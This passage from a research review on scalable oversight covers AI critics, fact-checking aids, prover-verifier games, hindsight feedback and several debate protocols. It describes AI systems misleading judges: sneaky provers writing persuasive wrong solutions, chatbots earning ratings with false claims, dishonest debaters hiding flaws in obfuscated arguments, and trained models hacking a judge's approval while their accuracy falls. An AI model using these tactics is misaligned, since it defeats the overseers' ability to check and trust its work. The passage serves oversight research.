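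Even a good critic can produce mostly false alarms when errors are uncommon. Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain a serious bug. The critic finds the bug in 80% of those and reports a nonexistent bug in 30% of the 80 sound programs. That makes 16 correct reports and 24 false ones. A reviewer who believes every report will reject 24 sound programs. Testing each report would let the reviewer discard the false ones.

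People helped somewhat by filtering CriticGPT's comments. Contractors who started from those comments often deleted some and less often added their own. Their critiques caught about as many bugs as the model's and contained fewer invented ones. These results measure the quality of the critiques, not how often the contractors would have accepted a bad program. Elasky and colleagues measured judges' verdicts directly, using much newer models, and found that the AI critics helped only the judges who worked through the problem themselves.

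### Evidence without the AI's verdict

People checking a factual claim need a source more than an argument. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. Their AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected verbatim quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It repeated this process 50 times per sentence, then took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

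The fact-checker labelled 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

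They then tested which parts of the fact-checker's output would help people with the 280 difficult sentences. Separate groups of about 72 raters saw different parts. The table compares each group with unaided raters, and "no clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
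| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate (71.3% → 79.3%) | No clear change (61.5% → 64.0%) |
| Verdict only | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate (71.3% → 86%) | Less accurate |
| Two full reports arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters who saw the whole report gained the most accuracy when the AI was right, but they lost accuracy when it was wrong. Overall, they were not significantly more accurate than unaided raters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who gets the answer together with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI. Showing raters only the verdict did no statistically significant harm, but the result was too close to the threshold to offer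 much reassurance.

Quotations may have helped even when the verdict was wrong because the AI can find a good source but misread it, and a rater who sees only the source can still read it correctly. The opposing reports, a one-round form of debate, contained twice as much text as any other version, and raters may have ignored them. The fact-checker also had not been trained to argue for both sides.

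The overall gain from quotations was modest and is not firmly established. Raters given quotations were right 73.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues report 69.3% for unaided raters, but their breakdown of the same condition implies about 67%, so the gain was roughly four to six percentage points. It was the only significant improvement among nine kinds of assistance, and it (p = 0.023) would not remain significant after a standard correction for that many comparisons.

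In a larger follow-up, people with quotations rated the difficult sentences and the AI labelled the rest. Their combined accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the human raters had no help. But people who had taken part before could join the follow-up, so practice may explain some of the increase. In a later round, unaided raters labelled 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round, and quotations no longer improved accuracy. Seeing the full report with the AI's verdict and confidence made practised raters less accurate than having no help.

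A designer therefore has to repeat the comparison as raters and models improve. Raters in the test of different displays checked about 14 sentences an hour, so checking whole answers this way is expensive. The scoring counted "can't confidently assess" as an error, though a project that supplies training data could discard those replies.

### Answers trained to be easy to check

Training can also change the answer itself. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model to solve school arithmetic problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model became accurate, but its explanations grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

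Their remedy was a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*. In each round, the researchers trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They then trained the prover in two roles. As the helpful prover, it earned most for a correct solution that convinced the verifier. As the sneaky prover, it earned most for a wrong solution that did so. The next verifier learned from both kinds of solution. Two conditions define success:

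- **Completeness:** the helpful prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind can produce.

No real verifier meets the second condition perfectly, so the researchers measured how much training a sneaky prover needed before it fooled the verifier. The amount needed generally rose from round to round. When the reward put correctness ahead of persuasiveness, the two provers seem to have developed different styles, which would let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics. A reward that penalised any unconvincing solution kept the styles closer together.

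After several rounds, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as easily as the original model's, and the solutions were correct much more often. They were still correct less often than those of the model trained for accuracy alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax* and suggest avoiding it by letting one model reason in any form and training another to turn the result into a readable proof.

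In the main experiment, 75 people judged equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, and their accuracy rose over the rounds of training. The correct solutions must therefore have become easier to tell from the wrong ones. If clearer solutions had only seemed more believable, people would have accepted more of both alike, and their accuracy would not have risen.

But the helpful prover produced those wrong solutions by mistake. Wrong solutions from the sneaky prover became harder for people to spot as training went on. This result comes from a pilot with only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue may have affected it. If it holds up, the same training that makes a cooperative model easier to supervise also teaches the model to mislead when it plays the sneaky role.

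The game also requires the correct answer to every training problem. Without those answers, the prover can only learn to convince the verifier. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded it for that alone, its accuracy eventually fell below 20% in the early rounds. They tested only school arithmetic, where a reader can follow every step. Extending the method to medicine or law would mean assuming that a model trained to write checkable solutions will also write them in subjects with few known answers.

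### Ratings given after the outcome

Some answers are easier to judge once their consequences are known. A shopper who asks a chatbot for a television with 8K resolution may be pleased to hear that a particular set has it, then discover at home that it doesn't. If the shopper rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation, before discovering the error, the rating rewards the false claim. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose *hindsight simulation*, in which a model simulates the user's decision and its result, and the evaluator sees that result before giving feedback.

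The method removes an incentive to mislead. An immediate rating depends on the outcome the evaluator expects, which the chatbot can inflate with a false promise. The simulation takes the outcome from a model of the world that doesn't need the conversation as input, so exaggerating a television's features doesn't improve the simulated outcome. Errors in the simulation make the feedback less accurate, but the chatbot can't cause them by changing how it presents the product.

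Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated shopping conversations, using feedback from a larger language model. They then tested two versions on 200 people across ten scenarios. A purchase that didn't meet the shopper's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8.

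| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers were equally satisfied with both chatbots at the end of the conversation, when an ordinary rater would have scored the chatbots. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, shoppers' satisfaction at that point did not correlate significantly with the value of their purchases. Once they learned whether the product met their requirement, their ratings of that chatbot fell by more than a point.

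The experiment shows that people can be better off with a chatbot trained on simulated hindsight. A model supplied all the training feedback, so the experiment does not show how well human raters would judge simulated outcomes. The participants also chose from prepared questions and received prewritten replies from the chatbot.

Shopping is a favourable case for checking advice because a table of product features shows whether the customer got what they wanted. Advice about a career or a treatment may take years to prove right or wrong, and a person can do well despite bad advice. Even here, shoppers who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a suitable product would never have found out.

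### Models that resolve their disagreement

Debate rewards each model for persuading the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead asked two models to find the right answer together. In each of up to five turns, each model read the other's argument, tried to identify the *crux* (the premise or step on which they differed), and then kept its answer or adopted the other's. A weaker model read the exchange and gave the final verdict, with no human judges involved.

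The questions came from three sets of very difficult multiple-choice problems. The researchers kept 620 questions on which the two models disagreed and one was right, so choosing between the two answers at random would score 50%. The table shows average accuracy for two pairs of models.

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
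| Two separate arguments, without replies | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Collaborative resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Stronger model's original answer | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Across both pairs, collaboration averaged 62.1% and debate 49.2%, so these judges learned almost nothing from debate about which side was right. But always accepting the stronger model's original answer would have scored 64.6%. Collaboration did worse than this rule for the first pair and better for the second. A developer could identify the stronger model from a labelled sample, without running any discussion.

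It also left little for the judge to do. The two models reached agreement on about 98% of the questions, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The accuracy figures therefore mainly show how often the models persuaded each other to accept the right answer. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an *agreement trap*. GPT-4o was especially changeable. In 86% of its recorded moves, it switched to the other model's answer, and many of those switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

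Agreement between two models can look like independent confirmation, so a human judge might also trust it too readily. The method assumes that both models are honestly trying to find the answer. If one is trying to mislead, the other may give in, and the judge then never sees the objection that a debate would have preserved. It would be safer to keep each model's original answer, show the judge the crux, and require the judge to check that point before seeing any agreement. An experimenter could compare this with showing the judge only the final agreement, using questions where the models are known to agree on a wrong answer.

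### Criteria that tell judges what to do

A checklist can direct attention to things a judge would otherwise skip. Courts do something similar when they give jurors written instructions on what a party has to prove. A checklist for judging a debate might include naming the claim the verdict depends on, finding the evidence for it and stating the other side's best reply.

The wording of a form matters because judges can fill it in without checking anything. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, for example, reported more factual errors in answers whose only fault was irrelevance. A judge can answer "Is this answer accurate?" from an overall impression, but "Paste the sentence from the source that supports this figure" requires the judge to open the source and gives a supervisor a result to inspect.

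Criteria can also reward the wrong things, such as clarity and detail. McAleese and colleagues reduced this problem by asking judges separately whether a critique caught a specified bug, whether it omitted any serious problem and whether it invented one. A fixed list still won't cover errors that its author didn't anticipate.

An experimenter could test a checklist in debate by giving it to a random half of the judges and giving the other half the same amount of time without it. The test should include debates in which the false side scores well on every item but lacks the decisive evidence. If judges with the list accept more false answers in those debates than judges without it, the list has made them easier to mislead.

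### Choosing aids for a 500-word answer

Suppose a rater has to check a 500-word answer that advises a homeowner to replace a gas boiler with a heat pump. The answer has 25 sentences and several figures, and no single aid would help the rater catch every kind of error it might contain.

| Possible error | Most suitable aid | What the rater does |
|---|---|---|
| The grant amount is wrong | Search results and quotations, without a verdict | Compare the figure with the official source |
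| A cited report exists but doesn't support the claim | A checklist item that requires the supporting passage | Read the paragraphs around it |
| The answer omits that the radiators may be too small | A written critique | Confirm that the omission matters for this house |
| The running-cost calculation contains a mistake | An answer trained to show checkable steps | Redo the calculation |
| The advice is accurate but suits a different kind of house | A simulated or real outcome | Compare the bills and comfort with what the owner wanted |

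At four minutes a sentence, checking everything would take about an hour and 40 minutes. In Jain and colleagues' data, the AI fact-checker had low confidence in its labels for about 15% of sentences. If this answer is typical, a human would check about four sentences, which would take about 15 minutes. Their results also imply that the AI labelled about 92% of the remaining sentences correctly, so it would still mislabel one or two of the other 21. The rater should therefore also check the figures the recommendation depends on, however confident the AI is, and a few other sentences at random.

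The rater should read the answer and note any doubts before opening the critique. Jain and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and others in which people over-relied on an AI's advice less when they made an initial decision before seeing it. After opening the critique, the rater can check each criticism against a source or by calculation and discard those that fail. If two models disagree about the running costs, comparing their answers can help the rater find the number in dispute, but the rater should still do the calculation even if the models later agree.

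The best combination in Jain and colleagues' study labelled 91.3% of sentences correctly, which would still leave about two wrong labels in a 25-sentence answer. If the errors were independent, only about one answer in ten would have every label right. The rater should therefore record which sentences they checked and against what source, so that someone who relies on the grant amount can see whether anyone looked it up.

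## Splitting an argument into parts a judge can check

With quotations and a critic, a rater can check a 500-word answer in a couple of hours, but nobody has time to check every step of an argument with thousands of them. In *recursive debate*, the debaters choose which part the judge checks. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to decide alone. The judge's verdict on that claim settles the whole debate. The prime-counting game in the theory behind debate works like this.

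### One argument followed to its end

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a pull request, a proposed change to a program. One AI system, Alice, writes the change, and another, Bob, reviews it. The table follows the paper's outline and adds an invented rounding error to make it concrete.

| Round | Alice claims | Bob disputes |
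|---|---|---|
| 1 | The new code calculates fees correctly, stores them correctly and leaves other features alone | It calculates fees correctly |
| 2 | The fee function returns the right amount for every order | It turns a fee of 2.5 cents into 2 cents instead of 3 |
| 3 | The function works out 2.5, passes it to a rounding library, gets 3 back and returns 3 | The library returns 3 |
| 4 | According to the library's documentation, halves round up | The live system runs an older version, which rounds 2.5 down to 2 |

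The judge now only has to find out which version of the library the live system runs. If every claim splits into four and the debate goes five levels down, there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible final questions, and the judge answers one. Alice doesn't know where Bob will look, so she needs all of her claims to hold up. If her code is wrong, then at each level either at least one claim is false or the claims don't support the conclusion, and an honest Bob wins by tracing the fault down through the levels.

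This method has a weakness because the debaters choose which question the judge answers. Suppose the judge would wrongly side with Bob on 1% of the possible final questions. A correct Alice would lose 1% of the time if the protocol picked the question at random, but a dishonest Bob who knows where the judge errs and can steer the debate to one of those questions may win every time.

His chances improve as the number of final questions grows. If each question independently has a 1% chance of being one the judge would get wrong, the chance that an argument with $n$ questions contains at least one of these is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is 63% for 100 questions and 99% for 500. Alice can exploit the judge too. She decides how to split the claim, so when her code is wrong, she can try to put the false step where the judge will accept it.

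### Rules added after debates between people

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges, mainly on physics problems. They found several tactics a dishonest debater could use to avoid defeat and changed the rules to block these tactics.

| What a dishonest debater could do | Rule added |
|---|---|
| Evade questions and steer away from weak points | Both sides state explicit claims, and the debate continues on one disputed claim |
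| Make true claims that together give a false impression | Either side can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Use a vague term and decide later what it meant | Cross-examination |
| Return to the same question again and again | Choosing the next claim costs a small part of the debater's score |
| Overstate how certain a claim is | A scoring rule that penalises false confidence |

Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of its opponent, saved at the moment the opponent made a statement. Suppose Alice claims that the fee function handles "normal orders". If Bob later finds an error on a large order, she could reply that large orders aren't normal. With cross-examination, Bob can ask the saved copy what "normal" covers. The copy was saved before Bob chose which part of the argument to attack, so it can't tailor its answer. If the answer includes large orders, Bob can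 show the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied, so in the human version a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement answered instead.

The scoring rule is meant to keep debaters from gaining by overstating their confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever turns out closer, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. A logarithmic score instead gives each debater $\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. The honest debater then scores higher on average, −0.10 against −0.18, because the dishonest one loses many more points in the rare case that the claim is false.

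Barnes and Christiano had to change how they chose judges, because many of the workers they recruited online were inattentive or reasoned poorly. To get careful judges who couldn't solve the problems themselves, they kept only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

None of these rules stopped a dishonest debater from building an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument that contains an error neither side can efficiently locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong and that some step must therefore be wrong, but can't say which.

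Hiding the flaw in an argument can take little skill, as an example from formal logic shows. Suppose Alice must defend a false claim, $F$. She picks a statement $A$ that neither debater can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. She then claims that $A$ is true and that if $A$ is true, so is $F$. Exactly one of these claims is wrong. If $A$ is true, the second is wrong, because $F$ is false. If $A$ is false, the first is wrong and the second holds, because in formal logic "if $A$ then $F$" is true whenever $A$ is false. Her opponent, Bob, can't tell which claim to dispute without settling $A$.

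Alice can defend each of the two claims in the same way, using new statements that nobody can settle. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 small claims. Exactly one is false, and Bob has no reason to suspect any one more than the others. If he disputes one at random, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching her.

The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because honest arguments can look the same. A dishonest Bob can insist that a sound 1,024-step argument must contain a mistake, though he can't say where. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, one debater who vouches for it and one who doubts it. Checking a single step would rarely help the judge tell the two cases apart, because almost every step in the unsound argument is right too.

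Barnes and Christiano report that they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about melting icebergs and one about a ball on a string. Two honest arguments that they only partly wrote out already had between 20 and 30 steps. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Their examples show that a capable person can hide an error this way, but not how often it would work, because they did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws.

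Sometimes the honest debater can explain why an argument is suspicious. Mathematicians can quickly prove that a large number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater could then claim that such a number has no prime factor below some point and none above it, and nobody could tell which half was false. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is far harder than checking the proof. They worry more about cases where an expert's suspicion comes from having seen many similar problems. The expert may be right to distrust the argument but have no reasons that a layperson could check.

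They conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments whose flaws, if any, a random search would find. These include short arguments, and long ones whose conclusions hold unless many steps are wrong. If a conclusion can be wrong only when at least 5% of the steps are wrong, checking 60 random steps will expose a wrong conclusion about 95% of the time. If only one step in 1,024 is false, the judge would have to check nearly all of them for the same chance of finding it.

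A later protocol, *doubly-efficient debate*, avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. For the pull request, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. An honest debater can then always win without disproportionate effort, but the debate no longer saves Alice from producing the full argument, which may be far too long.

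### Making the prover find the flaw

*Prover-estimator debate* still splits the argument into parts, but Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, states how likely each combination of them is to be true. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the last round, the answer comes from human judgment.

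If Alice calls a probability $p$ too low, she earns $z - p$ (scaled by a factor that grows as the debate goes on), where $z$ is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if false. If she calls it too high, she earns $p - z$. Bob loses whatever she gains. Before the last round, $z$ comes from Bob's own estimates for the next set of subclaims, so Alice also gains when his estimates contradict each other.

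Suppose Alice defends a false claim with four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can truthfully say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one, so he gives each a 75% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and calls his estimate too low, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time:

$$0.75 \times 0.25 - 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.$$

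Alice has gained nothing by hiding the error. If all four subclaims had been true and she had known it, she would have gained 0.25 for certain. The protocol rewards Alice for knowing more about her subclaims than Bob does, so an argument that neither of them understands doesn't help her.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's average gains in this way with not much more computing power than hers. They also prove that an honest Alice can guarantee herself a positive payoff against any Bob if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is *stable*. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion drawn from them has at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong.

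A review of 60 drug studies, 40 of which found that the drug works, is fairly stable. Ten of the 40 would have to be overturned to cancel the majority. If those ten were chosen at random, each of the 40 would have a 25% chance of error and the conclusion would always fail, so $\rho$ is 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all hold is much less stable. If exactly one step, chosen at random, is always wrong, each step has only a 1% chance of error but the proof always fails, so $\rho$ is 100.

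An honest Alice needs stability because a dishonest Bob can spread his doubts across many steps. He could give each step of a sound 100-step proof a 99% chance of being right and still claim that the proof fails. Each estimate would be off by one percentage point, so Alice would gain almost nothing by exposing it. The protocol therefore rejects an unstable argument when no other is available, even if both debaters know it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake. They suggest that future protocols could have debaters prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and keep debate for messier evidence.

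The theorem does not yet provide a training method. The bound on the computing power Bob needs grows by a factor of about eight with every extra subclaim in a split, so the bound is practical only when Alice splits her claims into a few parts at a time. Alice's guaranteed payoff for honesty shrinks by a factor of $\rho$ with every level, so the reward is harder to detect in long debates. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him needs the right answers, so training would have to find him some other way. The theorem also guarantees only average payoffs, not a right verdict in every debate.

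The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error caused by how the preprint defined stability. Three researchers who then joined the project found and corrected the error. A developer who relies on such a proof is relying on people to have checked it, which is the difficulty the protocol is meant to relieve.

### How little the judge has to read

The judge's share of the work can be very small. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate combined, to reach the right verdict.

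Imagine a computation as a network of $s$ simple logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names one gate where he thinks she made a mistake, and the judge needs about $\log_2 s$ bits to read which gate he means. The judge then reads the output that Alice gave for that gate and its two inputs, and checks whether they fit. The total is

$$\log_2 s + 3,$$

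or about 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion. The paper calls this cross-examination too, although Bob is pointing at Alice's written record here and not questioning a saved copy of her.

The main theorem applies the method to the judge's own calculation. In any debate that a reasonably fast judge could decide, Alice can write out the whole calculation and Bob can point to one step of it. The number of bits the judge must read then grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. It can't get much smaller. When the answer depends on all of a million bits, the judge must read at least 20, and choosing at random where to look reduces that by at most three.

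Of the 23 bits in the first example, 20 only identify where to look, and the verdict depends on the other three. A judge who reads only one step can't use the rest of the argument to correct a misunderstanding, as a judge who read it all might. The theorem assumes that the judge never gets that step wrong. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds Alice's mistake and obfuscated arguments can't arise. The paper leaves open how much a judge would have to read if the debaters had limited computing power or if some steps required human judgment.

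A count of bits is also a poor measure of a person's workload. Checking a logic gate takes seconds. Finding out which version of a library a live system runs may take ten minutes, and deciding whether a study's method was sound may take a day.

### Letting the opponent play the judge's errors

Prover-estimator debate and the query theorem both assume that the last human answer is correct. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving proposes a protocol for judges who are sometimes wrong. He models people as an *oracle*, which the protocol can question but can't look inside. He assumes that the oracle answers at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones.

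The protocol then lets Bob overrule some of the human answers. Before the debate begins, he commits to a rule that selects the questions whose answers he'll overrule. The rule may cover at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of questions. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, Bob replaces the human answer with any answer he likes.

Suppose Alice's faulty pull request would pass because people misread library version numbers. Bob can defeat her by using his allowance to put in the right answers to questions about versions. If her code is sound, a dishonest Bob can use the same allowance to put in wrong answers. Alice then needs evidence that doesn't depend on version numbers, such as the result of running the function on a fee of 2.5 cents. If both debaters play perfectly, she can win only with an argument that would survive any set of human errors as large as Bob's allowance. Like the stability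 condition, this requirement rejects some true claims because they rest on too narrow a range of evidence.

Bob's rule has to cover every question that might come up, so he could never write it out in full. Irving again uses a saved copy. Once Bob has seen the main question, the protocol makes a copy of him, named Cliff. Whenever the debate reaches a human judgment, the protocol consults Cliff on whether to overrule the person, then resets him so that he can't adapt to what has happened. It also tests Cliff on a sample of questions to confirm that he stays within the allowance. But Cliff would need to have thought through a great deal in advance.

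It is also hard to decide which questions the fraction refers to, because trained debaters may steer nearly every debate to the 1% of ordinary questions that people get wrong. If the allowance is 1% of ordinary questions, Bob could overrule nearly every answer in such a debate, and Alice could never prove anything. If it is 1% of the questions that debates produce, it is much too small, because the judge would get most of those questions wrong.

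Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could choose $\epsilon$. The protocol is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, so there is nothing to compare the human answers with. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and more time can sometimes give better answers, and that comparing these with the ordinary answers gives some idea of the error rate. Failing that, he said, a developer could raise $\epsilon$ until the system stops being useful and then lower it slightly. He conceded that this "isn't amazing". It finds the most protection possible while the system remains useful, which may be less than the judge's errors require.

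Irving's first suggestion is practical if the developer tests the final questions that trained debaters actually put to people. The developer can draw a few hundred of these at random from the debates, have specialists answer them again without a time limit, and count how often the original judges were wrong. Each round of training requires a new sample, because the debaters may be asking different questions. This check will also miss any mistakes that the specialists share with the judges.

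Dai's other objection is harder to answer, and Irving's reply didn't address it. Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether a particular program ever stops running, and the judge answers all such questions correctly. The questions that bear on this program are a tiny share of all questions about programs, so Bob can overrule the judge on every one of them and stay within his allowance. Alice can then prove only what she could have proved without a judge. The same might happen to her pull request, because questions about one company's code are a tiny share of all the questions people get asked. To avoid this, the protocol would have to set Bob's allowance as a share of the questions related to the dispute, and someone would have to decide which those are.

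Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, thought a single error rate was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed, and they err in a predictable direction when someone is manipulating them. Irving's post leaves errors to other methods when we know where they occur. For example, a designer who knows that judges favour jargon can deal with that directly and keep the allowance for unidentified errors.

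### Juries whose members err in different places

With a jury, a dishonest debater might be able to win on fewer of the final questions. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a separate 2026 paper by Voudouris and others shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce this risk.

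A lot could depend on this diversity. Suppose three judges each err on 1% of final questions and decide by majority. A dishonest debater then needs a question that at least two of them get wrong. If their errors are independent, about 0.03% of questions meet that condition.

| Judges and their errors | Chance that an argument with 500 final questions contains a losing one |
|---|---|
| One judge | 99% |
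| Three judges, all with the same errors | 99% |
| Three judges who share half their errors | 92% |
| Three judges with unrelated errors | 14% |

Even for the best of these juries, three judges with unrelated errors, the chance of failing on at least one question rises to 95% when the argument has 10,000 final questions. Five such judges would lower it to about 9%. The jury therefore has to grow with the argument, but only slowly if the judges' errors are unrelated. In the panel experiments, where the model judges probably shared many errors, going from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

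A debater who chooses the question can also look for one that most of the jury is likely to get wrong. By Condorcet's theorem, adding more jurors of the same kind then makes the verdict worse. *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* considers appointing a chair to decide how much weight to give each reviewer, but the chair may be unable to tell which reviewers are competent.

How the verdicts are combined also matters. Many systems that use several model judges average their scores. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky show in *ROPOLL* that this average stays biased at any panel size when a judge fails in a consistent direction, such as by flattering whoever wrote the answer. They propose replacing the average with a method that is less sensitive to extreme scores. The median is one such method. If four judges give an answer 3 out of 10 and a fifth gives everything 10, the average is 4.4 and the median is 3.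 Such methods protect a panel when a minority of its judges are faulty, but not when the judges share an error.

### Putting the parts back together

Even if judges answer every small question correctly, somebody has to combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues examine this step for a particularly hard claim, that a new AI system is not *scheming* (strategically pursuing a hidden goal). The evidence would be a large body of research, much of it written by AI systems.

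Splitting the claim doesn't remove the need for judgment. For example, a judge might have to decide how much researchers can learn about the new system from an experiment on a model built to misbehave, and experts could reasonably disagree about that. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true.

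They think current protocols have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another. In their example, ten papers each provide evidence that the new system is safe. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that it is safe, and each paper is twice as likely to report its result if the system is safe as if it isn't. If the reader treats the papers as independent, the odds rise to $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1, which leaves a 0.1% chance that the system is scheming.

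Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. After reading them, the reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers are worthless and the odds are even again. The chance that the system is scheming is then

$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.001 \approx 0.10,$$

a hundred times higher. A judge who checked every paper separately might find nothing wrong with any of them. AI-written research is especially likely to have this problem when copies of one model wrote it, and the people who review it may share biases as well.

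Prover-estimator debate can represent part of this, since Bob states how likely each *combination* of subclaims is to be true. He could say that the ten papers are probably either all right or all wrong. But with ten subclaims in one split, the bound on the computing power he needs grows by a factor of about a billion ($8^{10}$). Alice could instead sort the papers into smaller groups. Bob would then describe how the groups depend on one another, but his description could miss a link between two papers in different groups.

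Another approach is to rely on fewer papers. An AI system could pick the most important ones, but people would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having it produce a few new pieces of research that capture what the whole collection has established. A second system would try to predict the collection's conclusions from these alone, and the new research would score higher the better those predictions were. People could then examine a handful of studies closely. However, research that faithfully captured the collection would score well even if the collection rested on a false theory, and the new research would then rest on that theory too. Reviewers would still have to ask what the studies have in common, and they would have fewer pages in which to look for the answer.

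## Testing whether a protocol holds when models are trained to win

Most debate experiments have used people, or models not trained to win debates. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, so a protocol also has to work after training has repeatedly rewarded models for winning.

Training can make a rare trick common. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a model's answers contains something that makes the judge accept it 95% of the time, right or wrong, while the judge accepts 60% of the others. A tester who reads 1,000 answers will see the trick about once. One common form of reinforcement learning rewards the model for approval but penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. If the model originally gave answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$, and the answer earns a reward $r(y)$, then the best possible result of training is

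$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ means a weaker penalty. With $\tau = 0.05$, training multiplies the odds of the trick by $e^{0.35/0.05}$, or about 1,100, and just over half of all answers contain it. With $\tau = 0.03$, 99% do.

### Training against a judge with no opponent

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school arithmetic problems, using a model judge's approval as the reward. The judge saw each solution but not the correct answer, and it stayed the same throughout. The table shows how a model with 0.5 billion parameters did on 200 new problems before training and after 150 steps.

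| Size of the judge | Model's accuracy | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

The same model did not clearly improve when Wang rewarded it for correct answers either, so the judges may not have caused the lack of progress. But training on correct answers left its accuracy at about 32%, so the weaker judges' rewards seem to have lowered its accuracy. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained about five percentage points from training on correct answers but showed no detectable gain from training on judges' verdicts.

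In one case, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a wrong answer to a problem about three children who drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The solution worked out each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues write that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. Wang's results suggest that the judge's quality may matter more than this gap, but 12 pairings of model and judge were too few to separate the two explanations, and the judge was smaller than the model in only one pairing.

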